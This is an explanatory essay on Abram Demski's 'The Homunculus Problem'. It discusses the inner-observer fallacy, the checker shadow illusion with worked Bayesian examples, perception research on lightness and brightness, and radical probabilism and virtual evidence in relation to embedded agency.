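# Abram Demski's "The Homunculus Problem": explaining perception without an inner observer

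## The inner-observer fallacy and the problem Demski draws from it

The homunculus fallacy is the mistake of explaining a mental ability by appealing to a part of the mind that would itself need that whole ability. *Homunculus* is Latin for "little man", and in the usual example a little man inside the head watches whatever the eyes send in. Philosophers and psychologists have warned against this picture for decades. Abram Demski's homunculus problem is that people who know there is no little man still describe experience as if there were one, because they have no better way to describe it.

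Demski works on the theory of rational agents. Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys what goes wrong with the standard theory when an agent is part of the world it reasons about and has to treat itself "as just another physical system".

Demski posted "The Homunculus Problem" on the discussion forum LessWrong on 27 May 2021. Demski starts from the question of what it would mean for a model such as GPT-3, a text-generating system from OpenAI, to be honest with people. Demski understands honesty to involve conveying one's subjective experience, and it is far from obvious what would count as a language model doing that accurately. It is not obvious for people either, and most of the post is about people.

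### How the fallacy works

*Homunculus Fallacy*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary, illustrates the mistake with an account of vision. The retina records an image, and the optic nerve carries it to the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles signals from the eyes. The visual cortex passes its results to the rest of the brain, which "sees" them. Everything before the last step is true, if simplified, and an anatomist could fill in the details. The last step assumes a viewer inside the brain without explaining how that viewer sees. The only explanation on offer repeats the story on a smaller scale, with inner eyes, an inner visual cortex, and another viewer behind them who needs eyes too.

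This regress is the famous objection, but the account fails even with a single inner viewer. Stevan Harnad (1997), in *Re: The Homunculus Problem*, told a correspondent that the ability to see images is what needs explaining, and that carrying the images into the head is "just duplicating the problem internally". SelfAwarePatterns' *The problem with the theater of the mind metaphor* (2020) adds that the audience in this inner theatre is also the part of the mind that makes decisions and takes action, so the viewer contains most of what a psychologist would want to explain.

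The LessWrong entry compares the homunculus to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists invented to explain fire. Both were honest but failed attempts at explanation, unlike insisting that free will is simply free, which is a refusal to explain. The comparison seems right, and it helps explain why the fallacy persists. Most of the story about vision is good science, and the step that invokes the homunculus looks much like the others, though it explains nothing.

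The idea of an observer inside the brain used to be respectable. According to Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* (2019), popular works of the 1920s and 1930s, including children's dictionaries, commonly showed the brain working this way. You On AI Field Guide's *The Homunculus Fallacy* credits the modern form of the critique to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the fallacy in a 1971 essay. He defined it more broadly than belief in a little man, as the error of attributing to part of a person what properly applies only to the whole person, such as seeing or deciding.

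In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett criticized the form of this mistake that tempts scientists, which he called the "Cartesian theater". Descartes believed that an immaterial soul received information from the senses. Many people reject the soul but keep the rest of his picture. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* describes the result as a mind, now some component of the brain, that sits before a screen of incoming perceptions, interprets them, decides what to do and sends commands to the muscles. Saying that this observer is made of neurons doesn't explain how it perceives what is on the screen.

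Dennett accepted inner agents that are simpler than the whole they help explain. A theorist may split an ability into jobs, give each job to such an agent, and then split those jobs again. An agent that recognises faces does not explain how we recognise faces, but one that only reports whether the light changes sharply at one spot is harmless, since a simple circuit can do that. The splitting ends because each level has less to do than the one above it. Dennett (2001) endorsed roughly this sort of picture, which Bernard Baars had put forward in 1988. In it, a "distributed society of specialists" shares a working memory, the global workspace, whose contents go out to the whole system, so no single specialist has to be the audience.

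Some researchers dispute Dennett's solution. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that Dennett's later work is in tension with the idea that the splitting ends at an unintelligent, mechanical bottom. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that either Dennett or the psychologist Fred Attneave manages to reduce the homunculus at all. Whether brains divide up in this way is an empirical question. Either way, explaining an ability by parts that lack it avoids the circularity of explaining it by a part that has all of it.

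### What Demski adds

The phrase "homunculus problem" is older than Demski's post. Harnad's exchange and Lancaster University's glossary both use it for the fallacy. Demski uses it differently, complaining that people only treat the homunculus as a mistake to avoid and never try to fill the gap it leaves in the explanation. Psychologists with years of training against the fallacy still commit it. Demski's example is the checker shadow illusion, in which two squares that send the same amount of light to the eye look like different greys. The usual explanation is that the brain adjusts the colours "for us", which implies an inner observer who sees the result.

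Demski's definition of the problem has two parts. First, the homunculus fallacy is a very bad account of how brains and machine-learning models work. Second, people cannot say anything about what they experience, even about a visual illusion, without slipping into a "fallacious pattern" that separates the experience from an experiencer. Demski's example is "My brain shows me A being darker than B".

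Zipser's *On Perception* reaches nearly the same conclusion in a different way. Zipser grants that the homunculus cannot exist and that an infinite series of them would explain nothing, but finds that every attempt to explain consciousness runs into it, and so calls it a barrier as well as a problem. Zipser wants to understand consciousness, while Demski has the more modest aim of finding a way of talking and reasoning that could replace the bad one.

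Demski calls the problem a superset of the fallacy because an account can have the problem in either of two ways. It may rely, openly or not, on a smaller part that is really a whole agent, or it may be fully reductive, with every part mechanical, and have no place for experience. Building a theory from Dennett's ever-simpler agents avoids the first failure but not necessarily the second.

Demski's example of a reductive account that leaves out experience is a simple Bayesian model of the mind. In this model, the mind uses a world model, an internal representation of how things are, to predict what it will sense. It revises the world model by Bayesian updating, which means treating an observation as certain and adjusting all the other probabilities to fit. Suppose the world model gives a 30% chance that it rained last night, a 90% chance of wet pavement if it rained, and a 20% chance of wet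 pavement if it didn't (somebody may have run a sprinkler). The pavement turns out to be wet. Before this observation, the probability of rain and wet pavement was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of wet pavement without rain was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The new probability of rain is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.

That arithmetic involves no inner observer, but every proposition in it is about weather and pavements, so nothing in the model represents how the pavement looks to it. Demski connects this with embedded agency: in Bayesian decision theory and many other formal models, the world model covers only the external world, so the agent cannot reflect on what goes on inside itself.

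Demski asks only about experience as a physical thing that happens in brains. He sets aside the hard problem of consciousness, David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with any felt experience. University of Rochester's *The Explanatory Gap and the "Hard Problem" of Consciousness* introduces the distinction with a phone call. If you ask the person at the other end what they are aware of, they may mention the street, some clouds, a passing car and your strange question, all of which somebody else could check. The hard problem concerns whatever would be left over after all the checking. Demski's problem therefore still arises for readers who think the hard problem is a muddle or that nobody will ever solve it.

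Demski does see one similarity between the two problems, which is that the main danger in each is mistaking it for an easier problem. Here the easier problem would be to build a machine-learning model that introspects, meaning that it forms beliefs about its own states in a way outsiders can't. Demski says in advance that this would not count as a solution. That is reasonable, because a camera that logs its own exposure setting introspects in a very minimal sense, but it doesn't help explain how a person can know that two squares match and still see them as different.

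Demski never draws up a list of requirements, but the post implies three tests for any proposed answer:

- **No hidden observer.** No part of the account may quietly do all the seeing or experiencing.
- **A place for experience.** The account must allow true statements about how things look to someone, as well as about how they are.
- **Usefulness across many examples.** Demski wants a way of talking that "serves well in a lot of examples", and a trick that works for one illusion would not be that.

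The usefulness test is the least precise of them. Demski doesn't say how many examples to use or how to choose them, so two careful people could disagree about whether an answer passes.

### Is there a problem at all?

Several people who replied to Demski thought there was no real problem. One commenter blamed the English language, arguing that the brain does all the seeing, thinking and experiencing, and that ordinary speech only makes it sound as if a homunculus does. On this view, qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are biochemical processes like the contraction of a muscle, and "my brain" is no more suspect than "my arm" because "me" means "this body". The commenter proposed replacing "I am" with "this brain is", after which the homunculus "magically vanishes".

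The substitution improves the explanation of the illusion by removing the worst phrase in the original, which had the brain adjusting colours "for us". But the commenter now writes that "what the brain is actually looking at is a false image". This puts a brain in place of the people who looked at a false image in the original, which is the move Kenny objected to, and it doesn't explain how the brain looks at anything.

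The rewording also removes a correct distinction in the homunculus story. Demski wrote "my brain" and "me" on purpose, to separate what keeps seeing a difference from what knows there is none. If both become "this brain", then this brain knows the squares match and also insists that they don't. That may well be true of different parts of one brain, but an explanation still has to identify those parts and how they are related, which changing a pronoun cannot do.

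Demski's answer to another sceptic also applies here. This commenter saw nothing to explain beyond the fact that people perceive square A as darker than square B when the two are equally bright. Demski replied that the words "we perceive" already suggest someone who receives a corrected image. Demski's aim is to reduce everything to physical events and also to "recover whatever is worth recovering of our talk of 'experiencing'". By that standard, the "this brain" proposal partly removes the hidden observer but leaves experience about as obscure as it was.

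Hidden Structures' *Homunculus*, an essay written in answer to Demski, tries to dissolve the problem by asking when the observer appears. It argues that nobody needs to posit an inner viewer while a person is simply looking at something. The viewer appears when the person introspects, which splits their thinking into a level that examines and a level being examined. The person could then examine the examining, and so on, but a finite brain never completes the series, so the infinite regress is only potential.

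This is a better attempt than changing the pronoun, because it explains where talk of "my brain versus me" comes from without assuming that either existed beforehand. But it is explicitly speculative. It also doesn't explain what "cognizing" is or why people have the impression of being a single mind, so a reader would struggle to apply it to a new example.

A third commenter raised the most ambitious objection, at first as a joke. The commenter suggested attaching a language module to the Bayesian model and having it describe its processed sense data whenever someone asks about its inner experience, then added that humans, of course, have Real Experience, which is totally different. Demski found this hard to answer because it was unclear which opinion the commenter held. The commenter then argued seriously that people can be described at different levels. A description in terms of experience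 leaves room for an experiencer, while one in terms of calcium channels does not. On this view, anyone who asks why explanations of experience always involve an experiencer has assumed the answer by choosing to describe people in terms of experience.

The commenter also argued that an explanation that stays within the first way of talking is a tautology, while one that moves to a broader model changes what the words mean and so answers a different question. The commenter thought it would be better to change the question openly and ask why it is useful for creatures like humans to talk in terms of experience and experiencer.

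The commenter TAG attacked both halves of that dilemma. Theorems are tautologies too, in the sense that they follow from axioms, yet deriving them can be hard and valuable. Deriving facts about experience from accepted physics would be an explanation, but simply assuming that qualia exist would not. As for meanings, people say that Einstein had a better theory of gravity than Newton, which would make no sense if each theory were about a different subject.

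The other commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that someone who believes the sky is a big sphere, blue by day and starry by night, almost certainly does not mean exactly the same thing by "sky" as a modern physicist does. TAG granted that nobody can guarantee a word's meaning will stay perfectly stable, but answered that the physicist still has an alternative theory of the sky, not a theory of something else.

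TAG's argument is stronger. The objection works only if meanings change so much that the original question disappears, but the commenter ended up defending only the claim that they change a little. A little change is normal when science explains something people already had a word for. The commenter's replacement question is a good one, but answering it would still leave Demski's question unanswered.

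The objection exposes a weakness in Demski's wording. If any talk of experience counted as the fallacy, the problem would be insoluble by definition, because no answer could pass the tests. Demski's reply to the commenter is more careful than the definition. It roughly follows TAG's argument and adds that a model may include an experiencer without making it a homunculus "in a problematic way". Demski also suggests that the problem arises from treating experience as merely the final output of the world model, since it then never interacts with anything afterwards and starts to seem non-physical. Demski tentatively proposes finding other roles for experience in the system, but the reply does not say what those roles would be.

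## What the checker shadow illusion shows

Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published the checker shadow illusion in 1995. In the picture, a cylinder standing on a checkerboard casts a shadow across some of the squares. Square A is a dark square outside the shadow, and square B is a pale square inside it. A looks clearly darker than B, but they have the same luminance, meaning that the same amount of light reaches the eye from each. Readers can check this with Bach's animation in *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* by sliding A out of position or removing the board.

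The usual explanation is that the visual system estimates how pale each surface is, so it must allow for shadows. The MIT Perceptual Science Group page that hosts the figure describes some of the cues. B is paler than the squares around it and A is darker than its neighbours, which would be good evidence about their paint under any lighting. Shadows often have soft edges, while paint usually changes sharply. The corners where four squares meet also suggest that the edges there come from paint. On this account, the illusion shows the visual system working well, because people need to recognise objects far more often than they need to measure light.

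Demski accepts most of this but objects to the inner viewer implied by the phrase "for us", and argues that this viewer would also have the wrong experience. If the brain removed the shadow before showing anyone the picture, nobody would see a shadow, but Demski does. With great effort, Demski can also occasionally see A and B as the same shade before the difference returns. A viewer who receives only the finished picture shouldn't be able to undo the correction, though a defender of the inner picture could reply that the correction sometimes lapses.

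### The illusion in a Bayesian model

Demski claims that a simple Bayesian model of the mind cannot account for the illusion. Such a model might conclude that patch A is darker, which would be an undetected error. It might conclude that the patches match, in which case there is no illusion. Or it might split its probability between the two. None of these resembles a person who knows that the patches match and still sees a difference.

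The argument treats "shade" as a single quantity, however, and a model of vision needs at least two. Luminance is the reflectance of a surface (the share of incoming light that it sends back) multiplied by the illumination that falls on it. With convenient numbers:

- **Square A, dark and in full light:** 0.3 × 100 = 30
- **Square B, pale and in shadow:** 0.6 × 50 = 30

Suppose the model allows only these two reflectances and these two levels of illumination. A reading of 30 from square B could then come from pale paint in shadow or dark paint in full light, and the rest of the scene is needed to tell which is more likely. If the position of the cylinder makes it 95% likely that B is in shadow, and pale and dark paint are equally likely beforehand, then the prior probability is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for pale paint in shadow and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for dark paint in full light. After the reading,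 the probability that B is pale is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95%.

The same calculation for A, with a 95% chance that it is in full light, gives a 95% probability that A is dark. If the squares are independent, the model assigns a probability of about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) to A being dark and B being pale. It assigns a probability of 100% to both squares sending the same light to the eye, because both measured 30 and this example ignores measurement error.

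"Different surfaces, same light" is a perfectly coherent conclusion, and in front of a real checkerboard it would be correct. A model with separate variables is therefore not fooled, not unsure, and not blind to the difference between the squares. Demski's three options don't cover it. (A flat picture complicates things, since no real shadow falls on the page, but a modeller can handle that with another variable for the ink.)

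One commenter on Demski's post drew much the same distinction with three questions. Is the square on the board a darker colour? Is there a shadow over it? Is less light coming from this part of the screen? The commenter suggested that most people can't perceive the answer to the last question, so they answer one of the others instead. Artists might be an exception, because they practise choosing colours. Bach agrees that people answer a different question, telling readers who have just said which square is brighter that they were "actually (and sensibly) judging the material".

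The commenter was answering Demski, who had reported usually seeing the patch itself as darker and being able to tell this question apart from the one about the square. If that is right, the richer Bayesian model has solved the easier half of the problem. It makes sense that A and B still look like different paint after someone proves that they send the same light, because different paints can send the same light. It is strange that they also look unequal to a person who is trying to judge only the light, a question the model gets right without being told the answer.

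A modeller could reproduce the mistake by adding a visual estimate of the light that is wrong and doesn't change when the rest of the model is corrected. But this amounts to putting two models with different beliefs side by side. The modeller would still have to explain why the correction doesn't change the visual estimate, and why a person would describe that estimate as how things look.

### One picture with a weaker shadow

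In response to Demski's complaint about the visible shadow, one commenter proposed reconstructing the supposed inner picture by asking someone to compare the brightness of many pairs of squares, then drawing an image that fits all the answers. If the brain fully corrected for the shadow, that image would have no shadow in it. The commenter doubted this would happen, because the dark squares in the shadow look darker than the dark squares outside it. The image would more likely show a weakened shadow.

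With the numbers from the Bayesian example, for instance, removing the shadow completely means doubling every value inside it, and weakening it might mean multiplying those values by 1.5.

| Square | Light reaching the eye | Shadow removed | Shadow weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, in shadow | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| A: dark, in full light | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B: pale, in shadow | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Pale, in full light | 60 | 60 | 60 |

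In the last column, A is darker than B, which is the illusion. B is also darker than a pale square in full light, which is the visible shadow. A single picture can therefore contain both the illusion and a visible shadow. Any multiplier between 1 and 2 would produce the same ordering.

Demski had expected people's judgements of darkness to be "actively inconsistent", so that no single image could depict them. But Demski conceded that the obvious remarks about the figure fit an image with a weaker shadow. Demski suggested that finding a real inconsistency might require ratio judgements, such as "twice as bright", and admitted that the feeling of inconsistency might be made up.

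Given this concession, the visible shadow shows only that the simplest version of the homunculus story fails to describe the experience. It was supposed to show this of the story in general. The objection that the story assumes a viewer still holds, because the viewer needs explaining whether the picture has a weak shadow or none.

### What people report about surfaces and light

Vision scientists have tested something close to the commenter's proposal. In a typical experiment, an observer adjusts one patch until it matches another. The experimenter sometimes asks for a *lightness* match, where the patches look as if they came from the same paper, and sometimes for a *brightness* match, where they seem to send out the same amount of light.

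Arend (1989) describes an experiment that Arend and Robert Goldstein published in 1987. Two observers matched four test shades, ranging from black to white, under different levels of illumination. Their lightness matches hardly changed with the illumination, but the brightness of the same patches rose and fell with it. The observers could apparently tell that the paper was the same and the light was different.

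Two people is a very small sample, but later work found a similar split. In *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*, Blakeslee and McCourt (2015) review their earlier experiment with four observers. The observers made both kinds of match for seven displays, including a variant of Adelson's checkerboard and a photograph by Henri Cartier-Bresson. The instructions made a large difference when the target lay in a visible shadow or under a transparent layer, but no significant difference under even lighting. Other experiments in the review suggest that observers can also match the contrast between a patch and its surroundings, a judgement separate from both lightness and brightness.

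The checkerboard results help settle the disagreement between Demski and the commenter who separated the three questions. Vladusich and McDonnell (2014) built a computational model of these data in *A Unified Account of Perceptual Layering and Surface Appearance*, and report that the illusion was much stronger when observers matched the paper than when they matched the light. So the commenter was right that much of the effect depends on which question people answer, but Demski was also right that some of it remains when they try to judge the light alone. Vladusich and McDonnell explain the remainder by simultaneous contrast, the tendency of a grey patch to look paler against a dark background.

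Some people see surfaces less reliably than Arend's two observers. In *Lightness constancy and illumination discounting*, Logvinenko and Tokunaga (2011) tested 44 people and noted that lightness matches across different lighting are never perfect unless the scene contains many different surfaces. The matches also vary from person to person.

In matching experiments, observers are told what to compare, which might lead them to make a distinction they otherwise wouldn't. Logvinenko and Maloney (2006) avoided this by asking people to rate how different pairs of grey papers looked, with some papers in light and some in shadow. They analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, which represents the papers as points, with greater distances between papers that were rated as more different. If a paper in shadow looked just like a darker paper in light, all the points would fit along one line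 from black to white, but two dimensions were needed to fit the ratings. *Measuring Colour Dissimilarities Under Neutral Light Sources Differing In Intensity* (2008) describes this finding as showing that surface shade and light intensity both contribute to how different the papers look.

Madigan and Brainard (2014) failed to confirm this. Logvinenko (2015) responded in *The Achromatic Object-Colour Manifold is Three-Dimensional* with a new experiment on pieces of paper that faced the observer or slanted away, in light or in shadow. Shadow again added a dimension, and the shading on a slanted surface added another. The extra dimension seems likely but is not established, since one research group has found it repeatedly and another failed to confirm it.

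If these results are right, they count against an inner picture with a single shade of grey at each point. Such a picture can't explain why people match a paper in shadow to one sample when they judge the paper's shade and to a different sample when they judge the light coming from it. The results don't rule out inner pictures altogether, because someone who believes in the homunculus could say that it sees one picture of the surfaces and another of the lighting.

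Blakeslee and McCourt raise a more serious doubt about whether observers who match the lightness of a surface in shadow are matching how it looks. They think observers see the brightness of the patch and then estimate how the surface would look outside the shadow. In the Cartier-Bresson photograph, observers agreed closely about a wall that was partly in shadow, because they could look at the sunlit part. They disagreed much more about patches completely in shadow. If Blakeslee and McCourt are right, people may see something close to a single picture and work out the lightness of shadowed surfaces by reasoning.

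The spread in the answers suggests effortful guessing in the hard cases, but is weaker evidence about the easy ones, where the judgement seems automatic. The way observers talk doesn't settle the question either. Blakeslee and McCourt mention an experiment on surface colour that excluded people who matched brightness by mistake. They give an example of what such a person might say: "I saw the target as white, but it appeared darker". The speaker evidently wanted both "saw as" and "appeared", and both sound like descriptions of experience.

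None of this shows that perception is inconsistent, the stronger claim that Demski suspected was true. A visual system can represent surface and light separately without contradiction, just as a weather map can show both temperature and pressure at every point. It would be inconsistent, for example, to judge A darker than B, B darker than C, and C darker than A.

The psychologist Alan Gilchrist described an apparent conflict in observers' answers, which he called the "response paradox". When a shadow falls across part of a uniform surface, observers say the surface is the same shade on both sides of the shadow's edge. But when asked to pick a matching sample from a chart for each side, they choose different samples. Gilchrist found this in experts too, and denied that they were confusing lightness with brightness. Blakeslee and McCourt think they were doing almost exactly that, inferring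 the shade of the whole object but judging each part by how it looked. If so, the two answers are compatible, because the same paper can look different under different light.

*Lightness Constancy* reports a more direct test. Observers looked into two chambers, adjusted the illumination in one until it seemed to match the other, and then adjusted a patch until its surface seemed to match too. Luminance is reflectance times illumination, so if perception followed that rule, patches that matched on both counts should have sent the same amount of light to the eye, but they didn't. This is evidence that people's impressions of surface and lighting don't always fit together. Demski's idea of asking for ratios of darkness within one picture would test something else, because it doesn't compare surface with lighting.

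### Whether belief changes how things look

The illusion persists even after someone explains it, which suggests that knowledge cannot easily change appearances. Zenon Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, argued that early vision is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that people's beliefs can affect where they look beforehand and what they conclude afterwards, but not the visual processing in between. The persistence of illusions is a standard argument for this view.

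Many psychologists have since reported that beliefs, desires and emotions do alter perception. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) that none of these studies is convincing. Some measure what people judge or remember instead of what they see, and in others the participants may have guessed what the experimenter wanted. In one study they challenged, Levin and Banaji (2006) found that people judge a Black face to be darker than a White face of the same average luminance, apparently because of what they believe about race. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until many observers could no longer tell that they differed in race. Those observers still judged the same face darker, which points to a difference in the images themselves. Levin, Baker and Banaji defended the original effect in a commentary on the 2016 article, so the case remains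 in dispute.

How people *see* the layout of a scene can greatly change which shade they match to a surface. Blakeslee and McCourt describe an experiment in which a piece of black paper stuck out from the brightly lit side of a cube. With both eyes open, observers saw where the paper was and matched it to a near-black sample, averaging 2.85 on a scale where 2 was black. With one eye closed, they lost the depth information, and the paper seemed to lie on the dim side of the cube. Their average match rose to 5.2, a middle grey, although the paper and the lighting were the same. Blakeslee and McCourt suspect that the observers had switched from inferring the paper's actual shade to matching its appearance. That explanation applies less obviously to *Depth inversion with a 3D structure influences brightness perception* (2019), because its participants were matching brightness. One surface looked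 darker to them when the structure seemed to bulge outwards than when it seemed to curve inwards.

Neither experiment shows that a belief changed how something looked. Closing an eye changes the information available to vision, but hearing that A and B match does not. Pylyshyn's view would therefore explain why the squares still look different to someone who has just learned that they match, because that knowledge plays no part in the processing that determines how they look. His view can also allow for Demski sometimes managing to see the squares as equal. Concentrating on two patches and trying to ignore the board is a change of attention, and Pylyshyn always allowed that attention affects what people see.

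## Whether anything is observed with certainty

Demski later added a passage to the post about the claim, common among scientifically minded people, that nobody directly observes anything except raw sensory data. On this view, when a glass falls off a counter and shatters, you see only the light that reaches your eye and infer the rest. Demski thinks this reintroduces the homunculus, because it draws a line at which sensory impressions count as "observed" and so leaves an observer on the other side.

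### The falling glass

The usual reason for saying that we don't observe the glass is that its effects reach us indirectly and the brain has to interpret them. The same is true of the light, because the retina compresses its signal heavily before the optic nerve carries it to V1, the first part of the visual cortex to receive it. So anyone who says that we observe only light should concede that we observe only activity in V1. V1 in turn passes an imperfect, partly interpreted signal to the rest of the brain, so by the same standard we don't observe that activity either. Each step moves the supposed observer further into the brain, which is like giving the homunculus a smaller homunculus.

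Demski compares this to saying that there is no glass, only atoms. Someone who accepts that may go on to say that there are no atoms, only particles, and no particles, only quantum fields. They then can't be sure that anything exists until physics is finished. Demski would rather not take the first step: "There really is a glass, and we really observe it."

This position has two drawbacks, and Demski accepts both. Observing a glass doesn't mean observing every scratch on it, and the observation can be wrong, because the falling glass could be an illusion. The second is harder to accept, because many people feel that a sufficiently direct experience cannot be mistaken, and Bayesian updating has that assumption built in.

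The argument shows that "observe" can't mean "receive without loss or interpretation", since nothing in the brain meets that standard. But it doesn't follow that we observe the glass. We might instead observe nothing directly, or observe something inside the head that has blurry edges. Demski chooses the glass because people who deal with high-level objects care about how those objects interact. That is a good reason to talk about glasses, but a weaker reason to think that our experience extends to the glasses themselves.

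Indirect realists hold that people experience a representation in the brain, a sort of continuously updated replica of their surroundings, rather than the outside world itself. One of their arguments is that the outside world starts the causal chain that leads to an experience, so it cannot also be what appears at the end. This is a poor argument, because a recording of a concert comes at the end of a chain that the concert started, and it is still a recording of the concert.

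The indirect realists' argument from illusions is better. If someone hallucinates a falling glass, there is no glass to observe, yet they experience something. The indirect realist can say that the person experiences a replica of a glass, as in ordinary perception. Demski's realism allows for the mistake but doesn't describe what the person experiences instead.

Indirect realists still have to answer Demski's question about who looks at the replica. Their best answer is that nobody does, because having the representation is having the experience. But without an inner viewer, they differ little from direct realists. Both sides accept that there is a glass, that the brain represents it, and that the representation can be wrong. They disagree mainly about whether to call the glass or the representation the thing observed.

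Demski says that realism doesn't solve the whole homunculus problem. A realist can describe the checker shadow illusion simply, by saying that people see the two squares but misperceive their shades. But this doesn't explain why people still misperceive the shades after learning of their mistake.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Demski had used much the same argument in "Radical Probabilism" (2020). The title is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's name for his view that rational belief doesn't need a foundation of certainty. The post includes a dialogue between a character based on Jeffrey and a "Dogmatic Probabilist", who thinks every rational change of belief comes from learning something for certain.

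The dogmatist has glimpsed a cloth in dim light and become 80% confident that it is red. Jeffrey asks what the dogmatist learned with complete certainty. The dogmatist can't be certain that there was a cloth, because the object might have been something else. The dogmatist may be certain of having had *some* experience, but that is no reason to think the cloth is red. The dogmatist then proposes the photons, and then the individual light-sensitive cells, but has no detailed knowledge of either. The retina combines the cells' signals before it sends anything to the brain. When the dogmatist proposes the retina's output instead, Jeffrey answers that the optic nerve is noisy and that the primary visual cortex (V1) changes the signal again.

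The dogmatist needs a proposition that is both certain and informative enough to explain the 80%. Every candidate in the dialogue is either uncertain or too uninformative to do this.

Jeffrey's first alternative was a rule for moving a proposition A to some probability c short of 100%. Any other proposition B then gets the weighted average of its probabilities with and without A:

P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A)

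This rule is awkward because the order of updates matters. If you set the probability of A to 68% and then to 17%, you end at 17%, but in the reverse order you end at 68%. Demski prefers *virtual evidence*, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl championed and Jeffrey also came to use. It multiplies the odds of a proposition by some ratio without making anything certain.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a glass fell in the kitchen, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then glimpse what looks like a falling glass, which favours a real fall by 19 to 1. The new odds are 19 to 9, or about 68%. Later you learn that you may have been looking at a video, which you count as 10 to 1 evidence against a real fall. The odds become 19 to 90, or about 17%. If you had treated the fall as certain after the glimpse, no later evidence could have lowered its probability from 100%.

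The numbers work, but the second ratio is strange. Somebody who hadn't looked into the kitchen would learn nothing about falling glasses from hearing that a video might be playing there. The news matters to you only because it undermines your glimpse. If you became sure it was a video, you should go back to 10% and no lower. Multiplying ratios is only safe when the pieces of evidence are independent, and these aren't. Working out that 10 to 1 is the right figure would take a model of how glimpses go wrong, which virtual evidence doesn't include.

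A standard argument for Bayesian updating also challenges Jeffrey's view that people can rationally update in other ways. The argument is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who plans to update differently a series of bets that will lose them money whatever happens. Demski replies that this assumes the person learns something for certain and that the bookmaker knows in advance how they will respond. Without those assumptions, many more changes of mind are rational, though some rules still hold. For instance, the probability you give a claim today should equal the probability you expect, on average, to give it tomorrow.

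Demski is mainly interested in reasoning rather than perception. People and machines often change their minds by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. For example, a quick check might suggest that a large number is very probably prime. This result is a kind of evidence, but it comes from the reasoner's own thinking and is not certain.

### Whether the updating machinery needs a boundary

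One commenter on "Radical Probabilism" thought that the dogmatist had conceded too easily, because the dogmatist could be certain of having received a *message* about the cloth while allowing that the message might be wrong.

This works well for the glass. If you have a 95% chance of getting the message when a glass falls and a 5% chance when none does, the message favours a fall by 19 to 1, and the probability of a fall is again 68%. If you then become sure that a video was playing, the message was equally likely whether or not a glass fell, so the probability correctly returns to 10%. Throughout, you are certain that you received the message but not that a glass fell. The warning about certainty therefore applies to the glass but doesn't obviously apply to the message.

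The commenter also argued that there must be a boundary where the updating machinery begins. If the message gets garbled after that point, the machine is no longer a Bayesian updater.

Demski's main reply was that an agent that updates on messages has to model everything that could corrupt them, including its senses and memory. The standard guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn well also require the true state of the world to be among its hypotheses, so in a sense the world has to be smaller than the agent's model of it. The commenter found this point convincing, but thought modelling one more noisy channel was only a difference of degree. Demski liked Jeffrey's idea of doing away with the boundary, but said he had "not seen that he follows through" with a way to do so.

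The dialogue continues in the comments, with a better answer. The dogmatist points out that cameras don't produce virtual evidence unless somebody designs them to, so the designer still has to choose where input turns into evidence. Jeffrey agrees, but says the agent's own beliefs don't need a special class of "sensory" propositions to mark that boundary. This seems right. Every machine has places where signals come in, but it doesn't need beliefs about those places, and they needn't be what it observes.

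Demski went further in a later post, "Judgements: Merging Prediction and Evidence", which treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in "a glass fell" pays a dollar if one did, so a price of 68 cents corresponds to a probability of 68%. In an ordinary market, traders make predictions and a judge settles the bets. Demski replaces the judge with another trader, who has unlimited money and will buy every true proposition at any price up to a dollar. Weaker evidence is like a trader who has less money or who pushes the price only part of the way. Prediction and evidence then differ only in degree, and Demski calls both *judgements*.

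Demski doesn't apply the market to illusions, but one could be represented as a trader who keeps bidding on "A is darker than B" long after the rest of the market has settled on the two being equal. The market could then represent an appearance that the system as a whole disbelieves, which the simple Bayesian model could not. But a market contains many losing bids, and someone would still have to explain why this one matches how things look.

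### Agents that are part of the world

Standard models of rational agents avoid most of these difficulties by placing the agent outside the world, like a person playing a video game. Observations come in through one fixed channel and actions go out through another. The player observes exactly what appears on the screen. These models leave out introspection because the agent, like the player, isn't part of the world it observes.

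In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant ask for a theory of embedded agents, which are smaller than the world they live in and so can't hold a complete model of it. An embedded agent's model has to include descriptions at several levels, so that the agent can think about tables as well as the particles that make them up.

In "The Homunculus Problem", Demski also wants the model to be able to represent how things look to the agent. A robot could have a perfect diagram of its own circuits among its beliefs about the world and still have no way to represent that a square looks dark to it. The no-boundary argument also suggests that embedded agents shouldn't treat introspection as more reliable than sight. If an agent is a physical system, information about its own states has to travel through physical parts, which can be noisy too.

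Radical probabilism allows a little introspection, though into an agent's past accuracy rather than its experiences. An agent might notice that events it considers 80% likely happen 90% of the time, and raise its estimates. A classical Bayesian agent can't easily do this, because it has no beliefs about its own beliefs unless it studies itself as one more object in the world.

### Schwarz's case for certainty

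The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with Jeffrey that experience never makes us certain of anything about the outside world, but thinks a well-designed agent would be certain of something else. Schwarz, who wasn't responding to Demski, starts *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) from a gap in Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't say how an experience determines the new probabilities.

Suppose a glance at a tablecloth in a dim room raises your confidence that it is green from 30% to 60%. A second, identical glance should barely change your confidence, but an equally unclear look from a different angle should change it more. You can't determine from your beliefs about the cloth which kind of glance you have just had. Virtual evidence has the same problem. If you counted the same glimpse of the falling glass twice, at 19 to 1 each time, you would become almost 98% sure.

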